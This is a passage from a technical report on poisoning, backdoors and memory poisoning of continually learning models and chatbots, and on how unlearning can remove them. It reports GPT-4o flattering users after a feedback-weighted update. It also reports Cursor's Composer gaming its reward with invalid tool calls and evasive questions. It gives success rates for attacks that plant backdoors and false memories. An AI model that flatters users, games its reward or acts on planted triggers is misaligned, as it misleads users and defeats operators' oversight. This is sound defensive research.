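- When the attacker poisoned ten tasks and shifted the mean, iCaRL did better than EWC, although both learned more slowly than they would have without an attack. The stored clean examples kept the model from following the poisoned task all the way. For CIFAR-100 the store held five examples per class, or 500 in total, as many as a whole task.
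- When the attacker could add carefully aimed noise to every CIFAR-100 task, iCaRL did much worse than EWC. With no penalty to hold the parameters in place, it was more sensitive to the noise. The robust feature defence sped up learning and reduced the loss of accuracy.

A learner that combined stored examples with a penalty might resist both attacks, but Hu and Duan did not test one. However, Lin, Ye and colleagues (2026) warn in *Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* that a penalty can preserve a backdoor the model has already learned, and that poisoned examples in a replay store reinforce the backdoor each time the model trains on them.

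Lin and colleagues quarantine individual examples rather than whole tasks. Their method splits each class into two groups by the images' features and treats the more tightly packed group as suspect, because images that share a trigger tend to resemble one another. It trains the model on the rest first, then readmits suspect images if it can correct their labels reliably and their effect on training agrees with that of the clean data. This could save much of a partly poisoned task that a rollback would discard. But legitimate data of a new kind can also form a tight group, as 30 supermarket messages with the same phrase would. A model trained on the remaining mail would probably change their correct labels back to spam.

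## Chatbots changed by their users

Hu and Duan drew their tasks from a fixed collection of images, but a chatbot that learns in use gets its data from the people who talk to it, some of whom want to see what they can make it do. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and took it offline within a day.

### Had Tay learned, or was it repeating?

Microsoft built Tay to entertain Americans aged 18 to 24. According to IEEE Spectrum's *In 2016, Microsoft’s Racist Chatbot Revealed the Dangers of Online Conversation* (2019), engineers trained it on anonymised public data and material written by comedians, and expected it to pick up more language from its conversations. A few hours after launch, someone on the message board 4chan posted a link to Tay's account and urged people to flood it with racist, misogynistic and antisemitic messages. Tay sent more than 95,000 tweets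 in 16 hours, and many were abusive.

Microsoft's explanation changed over the next two days. It first attributed the tweets to Tay's learning and said that some responses reflected the kinds of conversation people were having with the chatbot (The Verge, *Twitter taught Microsoft’s AI chatbot to be a racist asshole*, 2016). It then blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills" (Spokane Public Radio, *Microsoft Chatbot Snafu Shows Our Robot Overlords Aren't Ready Yet*, 2016). Finally, in *Learning from Tay’s introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and wrote that a group of people had exploited a vulnerability, which the post does not name. The company said it had filtered and stress-tested Tay but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack".

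The most likely explanation for Tay's worst tweets is the "repeat after me" command, which made it copy what a user wrote. The Verge found that many of the worst tweets were such copies. Copying doesn't require any change to the model's parameters, so the command would presumably have worked as soon as Tay went online.

Some of Tay's offensive tweets were not copies of what users wrote. When a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay replied that he had "learned totalitarianism from adolf hitler, the inventor of atheism". IEEE Spectrum takes this as a sign that Tay had absorbed what the trolls taught it. The *Case Studies Page* of the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, a catalogue of attacks on machine learning, also lists Tay as a case of poisoned training data. PromptRiskDB, another such catalogue, adds that attackers used the "repeat after me" command to skew the data.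 But the Threat Matrix page cites only Microsoft's post and the IEEE Spectrum article, so it adds little independent evidence.

The Gervais reply could also have come from the public data that Tay learned from before its release. Tay's other unprompted tweets were inconsistent. It responded to one mention of Caitlyn Jenner with praise and to another with a transphobic remark, which looks more like text repeated from different Twitter posts than a lasting change in one direction. Microsoft could have settled the question by testing the launch-day checkpoint and the version it took offline with the same prompts. If both had given the Gervais reply, Tay's conversations with users did not cause it. None of these accounts reports such a comparison, so how much Tay learned from its attackers remains unclear.

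The right repair would have depended on whether Tay was repeating users' words on command or had learned from them. Removing the command would have stopped the copying, but anything Tay had learned would have stayed in its parameters until Microsoft restored an earlier checkpoint. Taking the whole system offline worked in either case. Microsoft's next chatbot, Zo, avoided politics and religion altogether. That approach also works without knowing the cause, but it blocks harmless conversations too.

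### An update that flattered its users

OpenAI's GPT-4o changed through training, without any attack. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI had released five major updates to the model since its launch in ChatGPT in May 2024. For each update, engineers first train the model on examples of good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely.

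The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Users sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

If an operator gives users' feedback more weight, a flattering answer can overtake a candid one even when users vote honestly and their tastes stay the same. Suppose the main signal scores the candid answer 0.8 and the flattering one 0.5, while the users' signal scores them 0.4 and 0.9. When the main signal has 80% of the weight, the candid answer wins by 0.72 to 0.58. When the operator weights the two signals equally, the flattering answer wins by 0.70 to 0.60.

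The updated model flattered people, and it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI had checked it in several ways before release:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests of skills, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users (an A/B test) | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on use by expert testers | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
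| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a release, but it mostly tested for direct harm by malicious users. It released the update because the test results were good, despite the testers' unease, and has since called that decision wrong.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI watched early usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. That night the company changed the system prompt, the instructions given to the model before each conversation, to limit the damage quickly. On Monday it began rolling back to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

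### Holding an update without knowing the cause

A quarantine that screened only for attackers would have released this update, because the votes came from real users and checking their source would have revealed nothing suspicious. The A/B test didn't help either, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal, namely whether people liked the answers. The forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

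The decision to hold an update does not require a cause. Let p be the chance that the update is harmful, H the harm of releasing it if it is, and C the cost of waiting for further tests. Holding is worthwhile if

p × H > C

Suppose the testers' doubts implied a one in ten chance that the update was harmful, and a harmful release would do 50 times as much harm as a week's delay. Holding the update for a week would then prevent five times as much expected harm as the delay causes. The calculation is the same whether the harm comes from an attacker, honest votes or a mistake in the training code.

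The right response after a rollback depends on the cause. If somebody had bought thousands of accounts to vote for flattery, OpenAI could discard those votes and retrain. If the votes were honest, it should keep them but give them less weight, or ask users a better question. If people's needs had changed, it should release the update. OpenAI restored the old version while it was still investigating, which protected users immediately but also removed whatever was good in the update, such as fresher data.

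The testers' doubts about this update proved right. OpenAI does not report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out well, so nobody outside the company can say how many good releases a rule of acting on such doubts would delay.

OpenAI has said it will treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (invented facts) as possible reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's judgment and the A/B test looks good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. These changes are sensible, but the broader power to block a release on a tester's judgment is more likely to catch a new kind of failure than a sycophancy test, which mainly protects against the one OpenAI already knows about.

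### A new version every five hours

OpenAI had days to consider each update. Cursor, a company that makes software for programmers, has described a much faster cycle for its coding model, Composer. In Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, the steps are as follows:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from users' sessions with the current checkpoint.
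2. It turns the users' reactions into reward signals and adjusts all the model's parameters.
3. It runs the new checkpoint through a set of tests, including its own CursorBench, to look for significant losses of quality.
4. If the results are good, it releases the checkpoint.

The cycle takes about five hours. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies. Whether an edit stays is a better measure than a thumbs-up, because it depends on what the user does with the code later. Flattery won't keep a faulty edit in the program for long, although an edit with a hidden security flaw might well survive.

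Cursor's model, Composer, twice learned behavior that Cursor did not want. Training penalized failed attempts, but Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command to one of its tools. Composer therefore began to issue invalid commands on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures. Later, Composer started asking clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because training did not penalize it for code it had not written. Cursor noticed that the share of responses with edits was falling and changed the reward.

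Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of exploitation is harder to get away with among real users than in simulated tests, because people trying to finish their work will complain. They also argue that raising the reward produces a better model if the reward captures what users want. The GPT-4o update shows how much their argument depends on that condition. Their post also does not discuss malicious users, who could use many accounts to accept bad edits and so reward the model for making them.

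Such frequent releases limit what quarantine can do. OpenAI took about three days after the rollout began to recognise the problem with GPT-4o. In three days Cursor could release 14 checkpoints, each trained on conversations with the one before. Small losses also add up quickly. If each checkpoint were 0.5% worse than the last on some measure, and the tests allowed differences that small, a week of 33 releases would leave the model 15% worse. As with the network monitor, comparing the model with a much older version would reveal the decline.

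Researchers are developing other ways to train on conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) trains a model using the user's next message. If someone asks for a summary and then writes "shorter, please", the method trains the model towards the answer it would have given had it already seen that message. Training on real conversations from a public collection improved the model's performance on standard tests without harming its other abilities. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), every method tested improved over two rounds of training on user feedback. The users in the second round were simulated, and two rounds are too few to show how a model would change over months. In both approaches, whoever writes the follow-up messages influences what the model learns.

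### Two hundred and fifty documents

A backdoor can pass release tests like these. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker may need only about 250 poisoned documents to plant one, whatever the size of the model.

Researchers trained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places in the training data. Training each combination three times produced 72 models.

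Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. The attack was meant to make the model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger. The researchers measured this by perplexity,

exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability of each token given the text before it. Text in which every token has a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and gibberish scores far higher. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

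The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, and the increase exceeded 200 by the end of training. The largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but the extra text did not weaken the attack. This may be because larger models need fewer examples to learn something.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. Their share of the training data is tiny:

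| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

In the mixture formula (1 − a)P + aQ, a is 0.0000016 for the largest model, so the share of text with any given feature can change by at most 0.00016 percentage points. If 0.1% of the clean text was already gibberish, the poison would raise this to at most 0.10016%, a difference too small to notice amid the ordinary variation between batches of web pages.

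ADWIN's threshold gives a rough estimate of how much data a general drift detector would need. Suppose ADWIN compares the share of gibberish in two equal windows of text, with the same false-alarm setting as before (δ = 0.002). To detect a difference of 0.0000016, it would need about 15 trillion tokens in each window, or 57 times the model's training set.

A more specific search could do much better. If the trigger phrase never occurs in clean text, anyone counting unusual phrases would notice 250 copies of it followed by nonsense. But the operator doesn't know the phrase, and another attacker might use ordinary words followed by fluent text. Even a filter that found all 250 documents and wrongly flagged only one clean document in 10,000 would produce about 26,000 false alarms in a collection of 260 million.

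A cap on each source's share of the data, which helped with spam reports, would not help here either. A cap of 0.01% would still allow a single source 26 million tokens, over 60 times as many as this attack used. The operator would have to cap the number of documents from each source instead, and an attacker could then spread the 250 documents over many websites.

Souly and colleagues confirmed the pattern with a different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German. They started from a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters, which is closer to what an operator does when they keep training an existing model. Poisoned data made up 0.1% to 5% of the training examples, but the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned a finished chatbot, Llama 3.1, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger was present. Again,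 the number of poisoned examples mattered far more than their share.

It is unclear how far this result applies to deployed chatbots. The largest model tested had 13 billion parameters, and Anthropic notes that the result concerns simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. More training on clean text slowly weakened the German backdoor, as it had the image backdoors in earlier studies. The rate varied with how the researchers had mixed in the poison, but they had too few cases to explain why. An attacker who added one document a day to a continually learning model would take eight months to reach 250, and the early ones might have lost some of their effect by then.

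### Changes that leave the parameters alone

Many assistants now keep notes about their users. The assistant saves short texts such as "prefers trains to planes", and software adds the relevant ones to the prompt in later conversations. The response then depends on the parameters θ, the stored memory m and the user's message x:

response = f(θ, m, x)

A change to the memory m can alter the assistant's behaviour as much as a change to the weights θ. OpenAI saw signs that memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

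Memory poisoning means planting a false entry in m. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested this on assistants that people use. The attack planted the intended memory in 24 of 25 attempts on both ChatGPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and in 22 of 25 on Kimi-K2.6. Separate tests measured how often the whole attack succeeded, from storing the entry to acting on it. For requests close to the attacker's subject, it changed the assistant's answers in 41% to 74% of cases, depending on the model, and its actions in 3% to 66%. For requests on other subjects, it changed answers in at most 1% of cases and actions in at most 5%.

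Such an entry lies dormant, like a backdoor, until the right subject comes up. If it affects 1% of unrelated answers, an operator who asks 50 unrelated test questions has only a 39% chance of seeing any effect. But the entry is text, so it is easier for the operator to read it.

Earlier reports claimed that this kind of attack planted entries over 95% of the time and usually succeeded more than 70% of the time. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) objects that those tests mostly used idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) points out that one attack through web pages worked only if the assistant stored the same text hundreds of times, which simply removing duplicates would prevent. The results from ChatGPT, Claude and Kimi are harder to dismiss, although 25 attempts on each is a small sample.

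*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents, which are assistants that can use tools and carry out tasks. Without poison, the agents completed 91% to 97% of their tasks correctly. With it, 55% to 67% of their responses moved towards the attacker's goal. A defence called memory sanitization, which cleans stored entries, cut that share to 27% overall and left accuracy on clean tasks at 93%. Attacks still succeeded 8% of the time at the easiest of three difficulty levels and 37% at the hardest, which is too often for an agent that handles payments to rely on this defence alone.

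A false entry can look entirely reasonable. Suppose an assistant reads an invoice with a supplier's new bank details and saves them. A fraudster could send the same invoice, but calling the supplier on a known phone number would confirm whether the account had changed.

Quarantine suits memory well because the software can record where each entry came from and keep a doubtful one out of the prompt until the user confirms it. The assistant can still use its other memories. In *MemPoison*, entries that arrived through tools or other agents did more damage than entries from the user, so an operator short of time could quarantine only entries from tools and other agents. Holding entries back can make an agent less useful on long tasks, though. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that saving freely and recalling often help with such tasks but also give attackers more openings.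 It also found that existing defences against malicious instructions in a prompt only partly cover memory poisoning.

If a false entry gets through, the operator can delete it from m without restoring a checkpoint or losing anything else the assistant has remembered. The source record also helps the operator find other entries from the same web page or document, and any summaries the assistant has since written from them. But deletion cannot reverse a payment the assistant has already made. And if the company has trained its model on conversations that the false entry influenced, some of the effect may be in the parameters.

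## Unlearning when every poisoned sample is known

An operator can delete a false note from an assistant's memory, but deleting a training example doesn't remove its effect on the model's parameters. Unlearning is easiest when the operator has identified every poisoned example, though operators will often find only some of them. In this case the forget set contains exactly the poisoned examples, and the operator wants to clean the model with much less compute than retraining would take.

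### Rollback and replay

The operator of a continually learning model can often remove the poison as completely as retraining from scratch would, with less computation. Suppose a model has had 100 updates and the attacker poisoned the 40th. The operator restores the checkpoint saved after update 39, skips update 40, and trains again on the data from updates 41 to 100 in their original order. This takes 60 updates instead of 99, and the model keeps what it legitimately learned after the attack. If the attacker had poisoned update 95 instead, the operator would replay only five updates.

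The operator has to repeat the training, because adding the saved parameter changes to the old checkpoint would fail, as reusing stored updates did in the FedRecover tests. The operator may also have to replace some labels. If the model labels its own training data, as the weekly jailbreak detector did, the labels it produced after update 40 may be wrong even though the prompts are genuine.

Replay also requires a clean checkpoint and all the later data. Haider, Nadeem and Rahman (2026), in *Physics-Aware Machine Unlearning for Cyber-Physical Systems*, point out that attacks on systems that control physical equipment often come to light weeks or months later. By then the operator may have deleted the checkpoint to save space, or the attacker may have tampered with it. A learner that discards each task's data after training, like those Hu and Duan studied, cannot replay it.

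### Splitting the data in advance

Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, proposed organising the training so that each example affects only part of the system. Their method is called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated":

1. The operator divides the training data into separate parts, called shards, and trains one model on each.
2. Within a shard, the operator adds the data in slices and saves the model before each new slice.
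3. To answer a question, the models vote.
4. To remove an example, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contains it, starting from the copy saved before that example's slice.

With ten shards and one poisoned example, only one model needs retraining. If 50 poisoned examples are spread at random over the ten shards, the chance that a particular shard has none of them is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so the operator will almost certainly have to retrain all ten models. Slicing helps little here, because each shard contains about five poisoned examples and the earliest is likely to be in one of the first slices.

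More shards would help, but each model would then learn from less data. With 100 shards, about 60 would contain none of the 50 poisoned examples. In a language model, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor, and that many would reach nearly all of 50 shards.

Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding saves time only while the number of deletion requests is less than three times the number of shards. At three times, about 95% of the shards contain at least one example that must be deleted. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, their sharding method, SISA, was 4.6 times as fast as retraining for eight deletions from a dataset of purchases, and accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. For 39 deletions from ImageNet, a large image collection, it was only 1.4 times as fast and accuracy fell by 19 points, although starting from a pretrained model reduced that loss to about two.

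A later comparison was less favourable. Li, Thuraisingham and Wei (2025), in *MUBox*, tested 23 unlearning methods on the same image classifiers. Removing 1,000 images from a SISA system with five shards took 96.5% as long as full retraining. Before any removal, the system was 84% accurate, compared with 93% for a single model.

SISA works much better when the poison is concentrated in a few shards. If the operator gives each supplier's data its own shard and one supplier turns out to be malicious, only one model needs retraining. But the operator has to choose the shards before training, so SISA cannot repair a model trained without them.

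Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA for people who want their personal data deleted, and deliberately left poisoning aside. They guarantee that the repaired model could have come from training without the deleted data. They considered this far stricter than necessary for a poisoned model, where the aim is only to undo the damage. If they are right, a less exact method that needs less computation might be good enough for poisoning.

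### What the approximate methods do

Approximate methods start from the poisoned model and adjust its parameters. L_R is the model's average loss on the retain set, and L_F is its average loss on the forget set. D_R and D_F are the average Kullback–Leibler divergences between the original model's answers and the adjusted model's answers on the same two sets.

| Method | Quantity that training minimises |
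|---|---|
| Further training on the retain set | L_R |
| Gradient ascent on the forget set | −L_F |
| NegGrad+ | βL_R − (1 − β)L_F |
| SCRUB | L_R + D_R − D_F |
| Retraining the last layers | L_R, with the earlier layers fixed and the last few restarted from random values |

Further training on the clean data (the retain set) is meant to overwrite the poison. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training on the poisoned samples (the forget set), so the model gets worse on them. NegGrad+ combines the two methods. SCRUB uses the original model as a teacher and trains the adjusted model to match its outputs on the retain set and move away from them on the forget set.

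For example, suppose a model with one parameter learns the average of 90 clean readings of 5 and ten poisoned readings of 9, which is 5.4. Retraining on the clean readings would give 5. Ten steps of further training on them, each closing a tenth of the remaining gap, bring the parameter to 5.14, so further training can stop too soon. Ten steps of gradient ascent on the poisoned readings at the same step size push the parameter away from 9, past 5 on the second step and on to −0.34, because nothing in the method stops it at 5. NegGrad+ settles at 4.5 if β is 0.9 and at 4.996 if β is 0.999.

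### Eight methods against deliberate poison

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025) tested whether eight approximate methods could remove the effects of poison when given the complete list of poisoned examples. Five of the methods are in the table. Of the other three, one continues training the last layers without resetting them, one adds random noise to each step of further training, and one, called selective synaptic dampening, shrinks parameters that matter much more to the forget set than to the rest of the data.

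The researchers trained an image classifier, ResNet-18, on the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs. They also fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model with 355 million parameters, for ten epochs to classify 25,000 film reviews as positive or negative. In most tests, they poisoned between 1.5% and 2.5% of the images and up to about 1.5% of the reviews. They limited each unlearning method to 10% of the original training compute, and also tried limits of 4%, 6% and 8%. They considered 10% generous because a tenth of the cost of training a large model is still a lot of money.

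They began with an indiscriminate attack, meant to lower the classifier's accuracy on all images. The attacker picks a set of bad parameter values, then alters some training images so that the overall gradient at those values is close to zero. Training that reaches them has no reason to leave. The researchers let the attacker change pixels without limit, which they concede may be unrealistic. These are the accuracies after unlearning with the full budget:

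| Method | 750 poisoned images | 1,250 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 81.7% | 69.6% |
| Further training | 87.7% | 86.7% |
| SCRUB | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| Last three layers, continued | 71.2% | 63.8% |
| Last three layers, restarted | 49.9% | 43.3% |
| Gradient ascent or NegGrad+ | 10% | 10% |
| Retraining from scratch | 89.2% | 89.2% |

Further training, the simplest method, worked best. With 1,250 poisoned images, it recovered 87% of the lost accuracy using a tenth of the compute needed for retraining, and about 85% using 4%. SCRUB also helped considerably, although Pawelczyk and colleagues write that it "completely fails" on this attack. Changing only the last layers made the model worse, and gradient ascent and NegGrad+ reduced it to random guessing among ten classes.

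The targeted attack on images was harder to undo. In this attack, the attacker makes small changes to correctly labelled training images so that the model will misclassify one particular test image. Further training and both last-layer methods generally kept the classifier accurate but removed little or none of the attack's effect. Gradient ascent removed some of it but lowered accuracy by well over ten points. These results cover only the images on which the attack had worked, about 29 of the 100 chosen.

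For the language model, the attacker used "Disney" as a trigger and altered the labels of the 355 training reviews that mentioned it. No method tested fully removed this backdoor without harming the model. Gradient ascent had helped somewhat with the image classifier but did not help in the same way here. Restarting the last layers also failed, and the researchers suspect that it damaged GPT-2's basic ability to produce text.

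### A test for traces of the poison

An operator can check for a known backdoor by trying the trigger. Some effects of training data are not visible in the model's answers, so Pawelczyk and colleagues designed a third kind of poison to measure them. It does no noticeable harm. They add random noise to some training images and keep a record of it, then look for a trace of that noise in the trained model:

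1. For each chosen image, they draw a noise vector ξ from a bell curve with standard deviation ε, add it to the pixels, and store it.
2. They train the model on the noisy images and run the unlearning method with those images as the forget set.
3. They return to the original image, without the noise, and calculate g, the gradient of the model's loss with respect to the pixels.
4. They calculate the score (g · ξ) / (ε‖g‖), where ‖g‖ is the length of g.

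If the model never trained on the noise ξ, g is independent of ξ, and the scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training on the noise shifts the mean. For example, suppose an image has two pixels, ε is 1, the stored noise is (0.6, −0.8) and g is (3, −4). The score is then 5/5 = 1, whereas fresh noise of (0.8, 0.6) would score 0. A single score can't show whether the model trained on the noise, but the average of 750 scores should be within about 0.04 of zero if it didn't. In one example, the average was 0.35 from zero before unlearning and 0.23 after further training with added noise, so about two-thirds of the shift remained.

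To compare methods, the researchers set a threshold that 1% of fresh noise vectors exceed and counted how many of the stored ones exceeded it. A perfectly cleaned model would give 1%. These are the results for CIFAR-10 with 1.5% of the images poisoned:

| Method | Accuracy | Stored noise recognised |
|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | – | 2.8% |
| Further training | 90.2% | 2.8% |
| Last three layers, continued | 90.2% | 2.7% |
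| Last three layers, restarted | 88.8% | 2.6% |
| NegGrad+ | 85.0% | 2.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 62.1% | 1.8% |
| Further training with added noise | 87.3% | 1.5% |
| Retraining from scratch | 89.9% | 1.0% |

Further training repaired most of the indiscriminate damage but removed none of this trace. Adding noise to the training steps removed most of the trace for images, but lowered accuracy on the film reviews by about ten points.

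The usual check on unlearning, which classifies an example as training data if the model's loss on it is low, would have missed these failures. Most of the methods passed, but at a false-alarm rate of 1% the check could hardly identify training examples even before unlearning, so passing it was weak evidence that unlearning had worked.

A remaining trace of harmless noise is more a privacy problem than a safety problem. An operator who only wants to stop an attack might reasonably accept a model that fails this test, as long as the attack no longer works. The targeted results are worse for that operator because the attack itself survived. *Position* (2026), a paper on how researchers use the term "machine unlearning" for language models, argues that poison is a particularly informative test because it shows whether the data still influences the model's behaviour, not just whether the model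 avoids repeating certain text. Clean data can also leave traces. *The Unseen Threat* (2026) reports that models which had "unlearned" clean examples still recognised slightly altered versions of them more often than retrained models did.

### Why clean data may not repair the model

Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that poison may move the parameters further than ordinary data does, so undoing its effect takes more steps than the budget allows. They tested this with a linear classifier built on ResNet-18's features. Removing 384 poisoned examples and retraining changed the classifier's parameters much more than removing 384 random clean ones.

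The other explanation is that the poison can move the model in a direction that the clean data don't constrain. Suppose a model has two parameters and the clean data provide information only about the first. Training on clean data alone would give (5, 0), and the poison moves the model to (5.5, 3). Further training on clean data brings the first parameter back to 5 but leaves the second at 3, because no clean example affects it.

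The researchers looked for this effect in a linear regression with 1,000 input features, only 50 of them informative. After an indiscriminate attack, the direction back to the clean model was nearly perpendicular to the steps that clean data produced. When they instead removed 3,200 ordinary examples, a number chosen to make the total change equally large, clean data moved the model in a useful direction. They conclude that a method must use the poisoned examples to remove the effects of those examples completely.

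Both explanations are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from linear models. The second is also hard to reconcile with the image classifier results, where further training on clean data repaired most of the damage from the same type of attack. Perhaps a network can recover its accuracy without returning to the parameters it would have had without the poisoning. If so, further training might restore what can be measured on the clean data, such as average accuracy, but leave a targeted error in place because few clean images resemble the target.

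After concept drift, further training on the whole retain set would bring back outdated patterns, as replaying old examples does. The operator could use only recent clean data, but that would leave fewer examples for correcting the model.

### Why reversing the training goes wrong

Gradient ascent on the poisoned examples often harms the model, though it looks like the natural next step if clean data are not enough. *Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues, 2025) explains that the forget set and the retain set usually have something in common, so making the model worse on one makes it worse on the other.

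They start with a forget set chosen at random from clean data. A model retrained without those examples should do about as well on them as on any other new data. If the forget set has n examples, the chance that its accuracy differs from the model's general accuracy by at least e is no more than

2 exp(−2ne²)

For 1,000 examples and a difference of five percentage points, this is about 1.3%. A method that deliberately drives accuracy on the forget set far below accuracy on the test data therefore moves the model away from the retrained model.

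In a simple case of logistic regression, combining gradient ascent with descent can provably move the parameters in the opposite direction from retraining. Every step then takes the model further from the retrained one, so leaving it unchanged would be better.

They also constructed a small example in which later training cannot undo the harm. A classifier has to separate 14 points on a line: five negative ones at −1, four positive at 1, one negative at 3 and four positive at 4. The operator wants to forget two of the four points at 4. Retraining gives a boundary that gets 11 of the remaining 12 right. Ascent on the two forgotten points cancels the effect of the two that should stay, so the model ends up with a boundary that would suit the data if nothing were at 4. It gets the other ten points right and the two remaining points at 4 wrong. This boundary is a local optimum, so further training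 on the retain set may not move the model out of it.

The spam filter could have the same problem. Suppose the operator learns that a spammer sent 30 messages with the phrase "confirm your delivery slot" and marked them as harmless, while a real supermarket was sending similar messages. Ascent on those 30 messages would teach the filter to treat the phrase as a sign of spam, and the supermarket's messages would go back to the junk folder.

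The analysis mainly concerns clean forget sets, so it doesn't apply equally to all poisoned data. When the attacker has flipped the labels, a retrained model should predict different ones, so some ascent is reasonable. In the targeted image attack, the labels are correct, so ascent trains the model to misclassify those images. This may be why it reduced the classifier's accuracy so much.

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues also compared groups of 100 unlearned image classifiers with groups of 100 retrained ones. Gradient ascent usually either left the model almost unchanged or broke it. Some runs looked successful when the task was to forget only ten random images. But finding those runs required choosing the step size and stopping time after seeing the comparison with retrained models, and an operator who had those models would not need unlearning.

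### Better results against simpler attacks

In MUBox, Li and colleagues also gave each method the full list of poisoned images and got more encouraging results. They used two attacks on a CIFAR-10 classifier. The first swapped the labels of 2,500 or 5,000 images between pairs of classes. The second planted a backdoor by adding a small patch to the corner of 5,000 images and relabelling them as one class.

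Most of the methods removed the backdoor and kept the classifier accurate. After retraining, about 10% of test images with the patch were still assigned to the attacker's class, but only because a tenth of the test images belong to that class. FCS and NIU, two entries in a 2023 unlearning competition, had been among the best methods against 2,500 swapped labels but failed against the backdoor. FCS left 35% of the patched images assigned to the attacker's class. SCRUB did well against both attacks, although it had failed against the targeted attack in the other study.

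The amount of poison also mattered. With 2,500 swapped labels, a method called PGU restored accuracy but did not forget the wrong labels. With 5,000, it did not preserve accuracy either.

The difference between the two studies probably comes from the attacks. Swapped labels and a patch with a false label contradict the clean data, because the retain set is full of similar images with the right labels. Small changes to correctly labelled images create no such conflict. Pawelczyk and colleagues give a similar explanation for why selective synaptic dampening failed in their tests after doing well in earlier ones, describing their own attacks as more adversarial. An operator therefore shouldn't choose a method just because it removed a different backdoor.

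### A repair guided by physical rules

Haider, Nadeem and Rahman tried to choose a better direction for gradient ascent. They trained two neural networks in a simulated power grid, one to control ten electric-car charging stations and one to control five solar inverters. The attacker left the sensor readings unchanged but replaced the correct outputs with the maximum power, regardless of what the grid could supply. The poisoned charging controller drew 500 kW, compared with 27 kW normally.

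Ordinary gradient ascent followed by training on clean data appeared to work when judged by error, but the charging controller still drew 115 kW. Averaged over the two controllers, the error on the poisoned labels rose from 0.003 to 0.47, close to the 0.52 of a retrained model, and the error on clean data fell from 0.21 to 0.018. The charging controller's outputs also broke the rule that power equals voltage times current in two-thirds of the test cases, compared with a quarter for a controller that had never been poisoned.

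Their new method adds a penalty for breaking such rules, both during ascent and afterwards. It minimises

−L_F + λR + μ‖w − w₀‖²

where R measures how badly the outputs violate the physical rules, w₀ stands for the poisoned parameters, and λ and μ set the weights of the penalties. The last term keeps the parameters from running away. The charging controller went back to 27 kW, as it also did after rollback, SISA or full retraining.

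Haider and colleagues did not run Pawelczyk and colleagues' tests on their method, so it is unknown whether the method would remove a targeted attack or the noise trace. Their comparison with ordinary ascent is also somewhat uneven, because the original training used the physical rules but the ordinary method's clean-up phase did not. Part of the improvement may therefore come simply from restoring those rules. Many models also have no equivalent of R, since no law of physics determines whether a message about a delivery slot is spam.

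Rollback repaired the charging controller in two seconds, compared with 38 for the new method, because the attack came last and left no later updates to replay. An operator with a clean checkpoint and the later data should consider replay first, especially for recent poison. If the attacker poisoned one of the last ten of 100 updates, and each update takes the same compute, exact replay needs less than the 10% compute budget with which the approximate methods failed. For older poison, the operator could try an approximate method on a copy of the model, repeat the known attack against it, and keep the copy out of use if the attack still works.

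## Unlearning when only some poisoned samples are found

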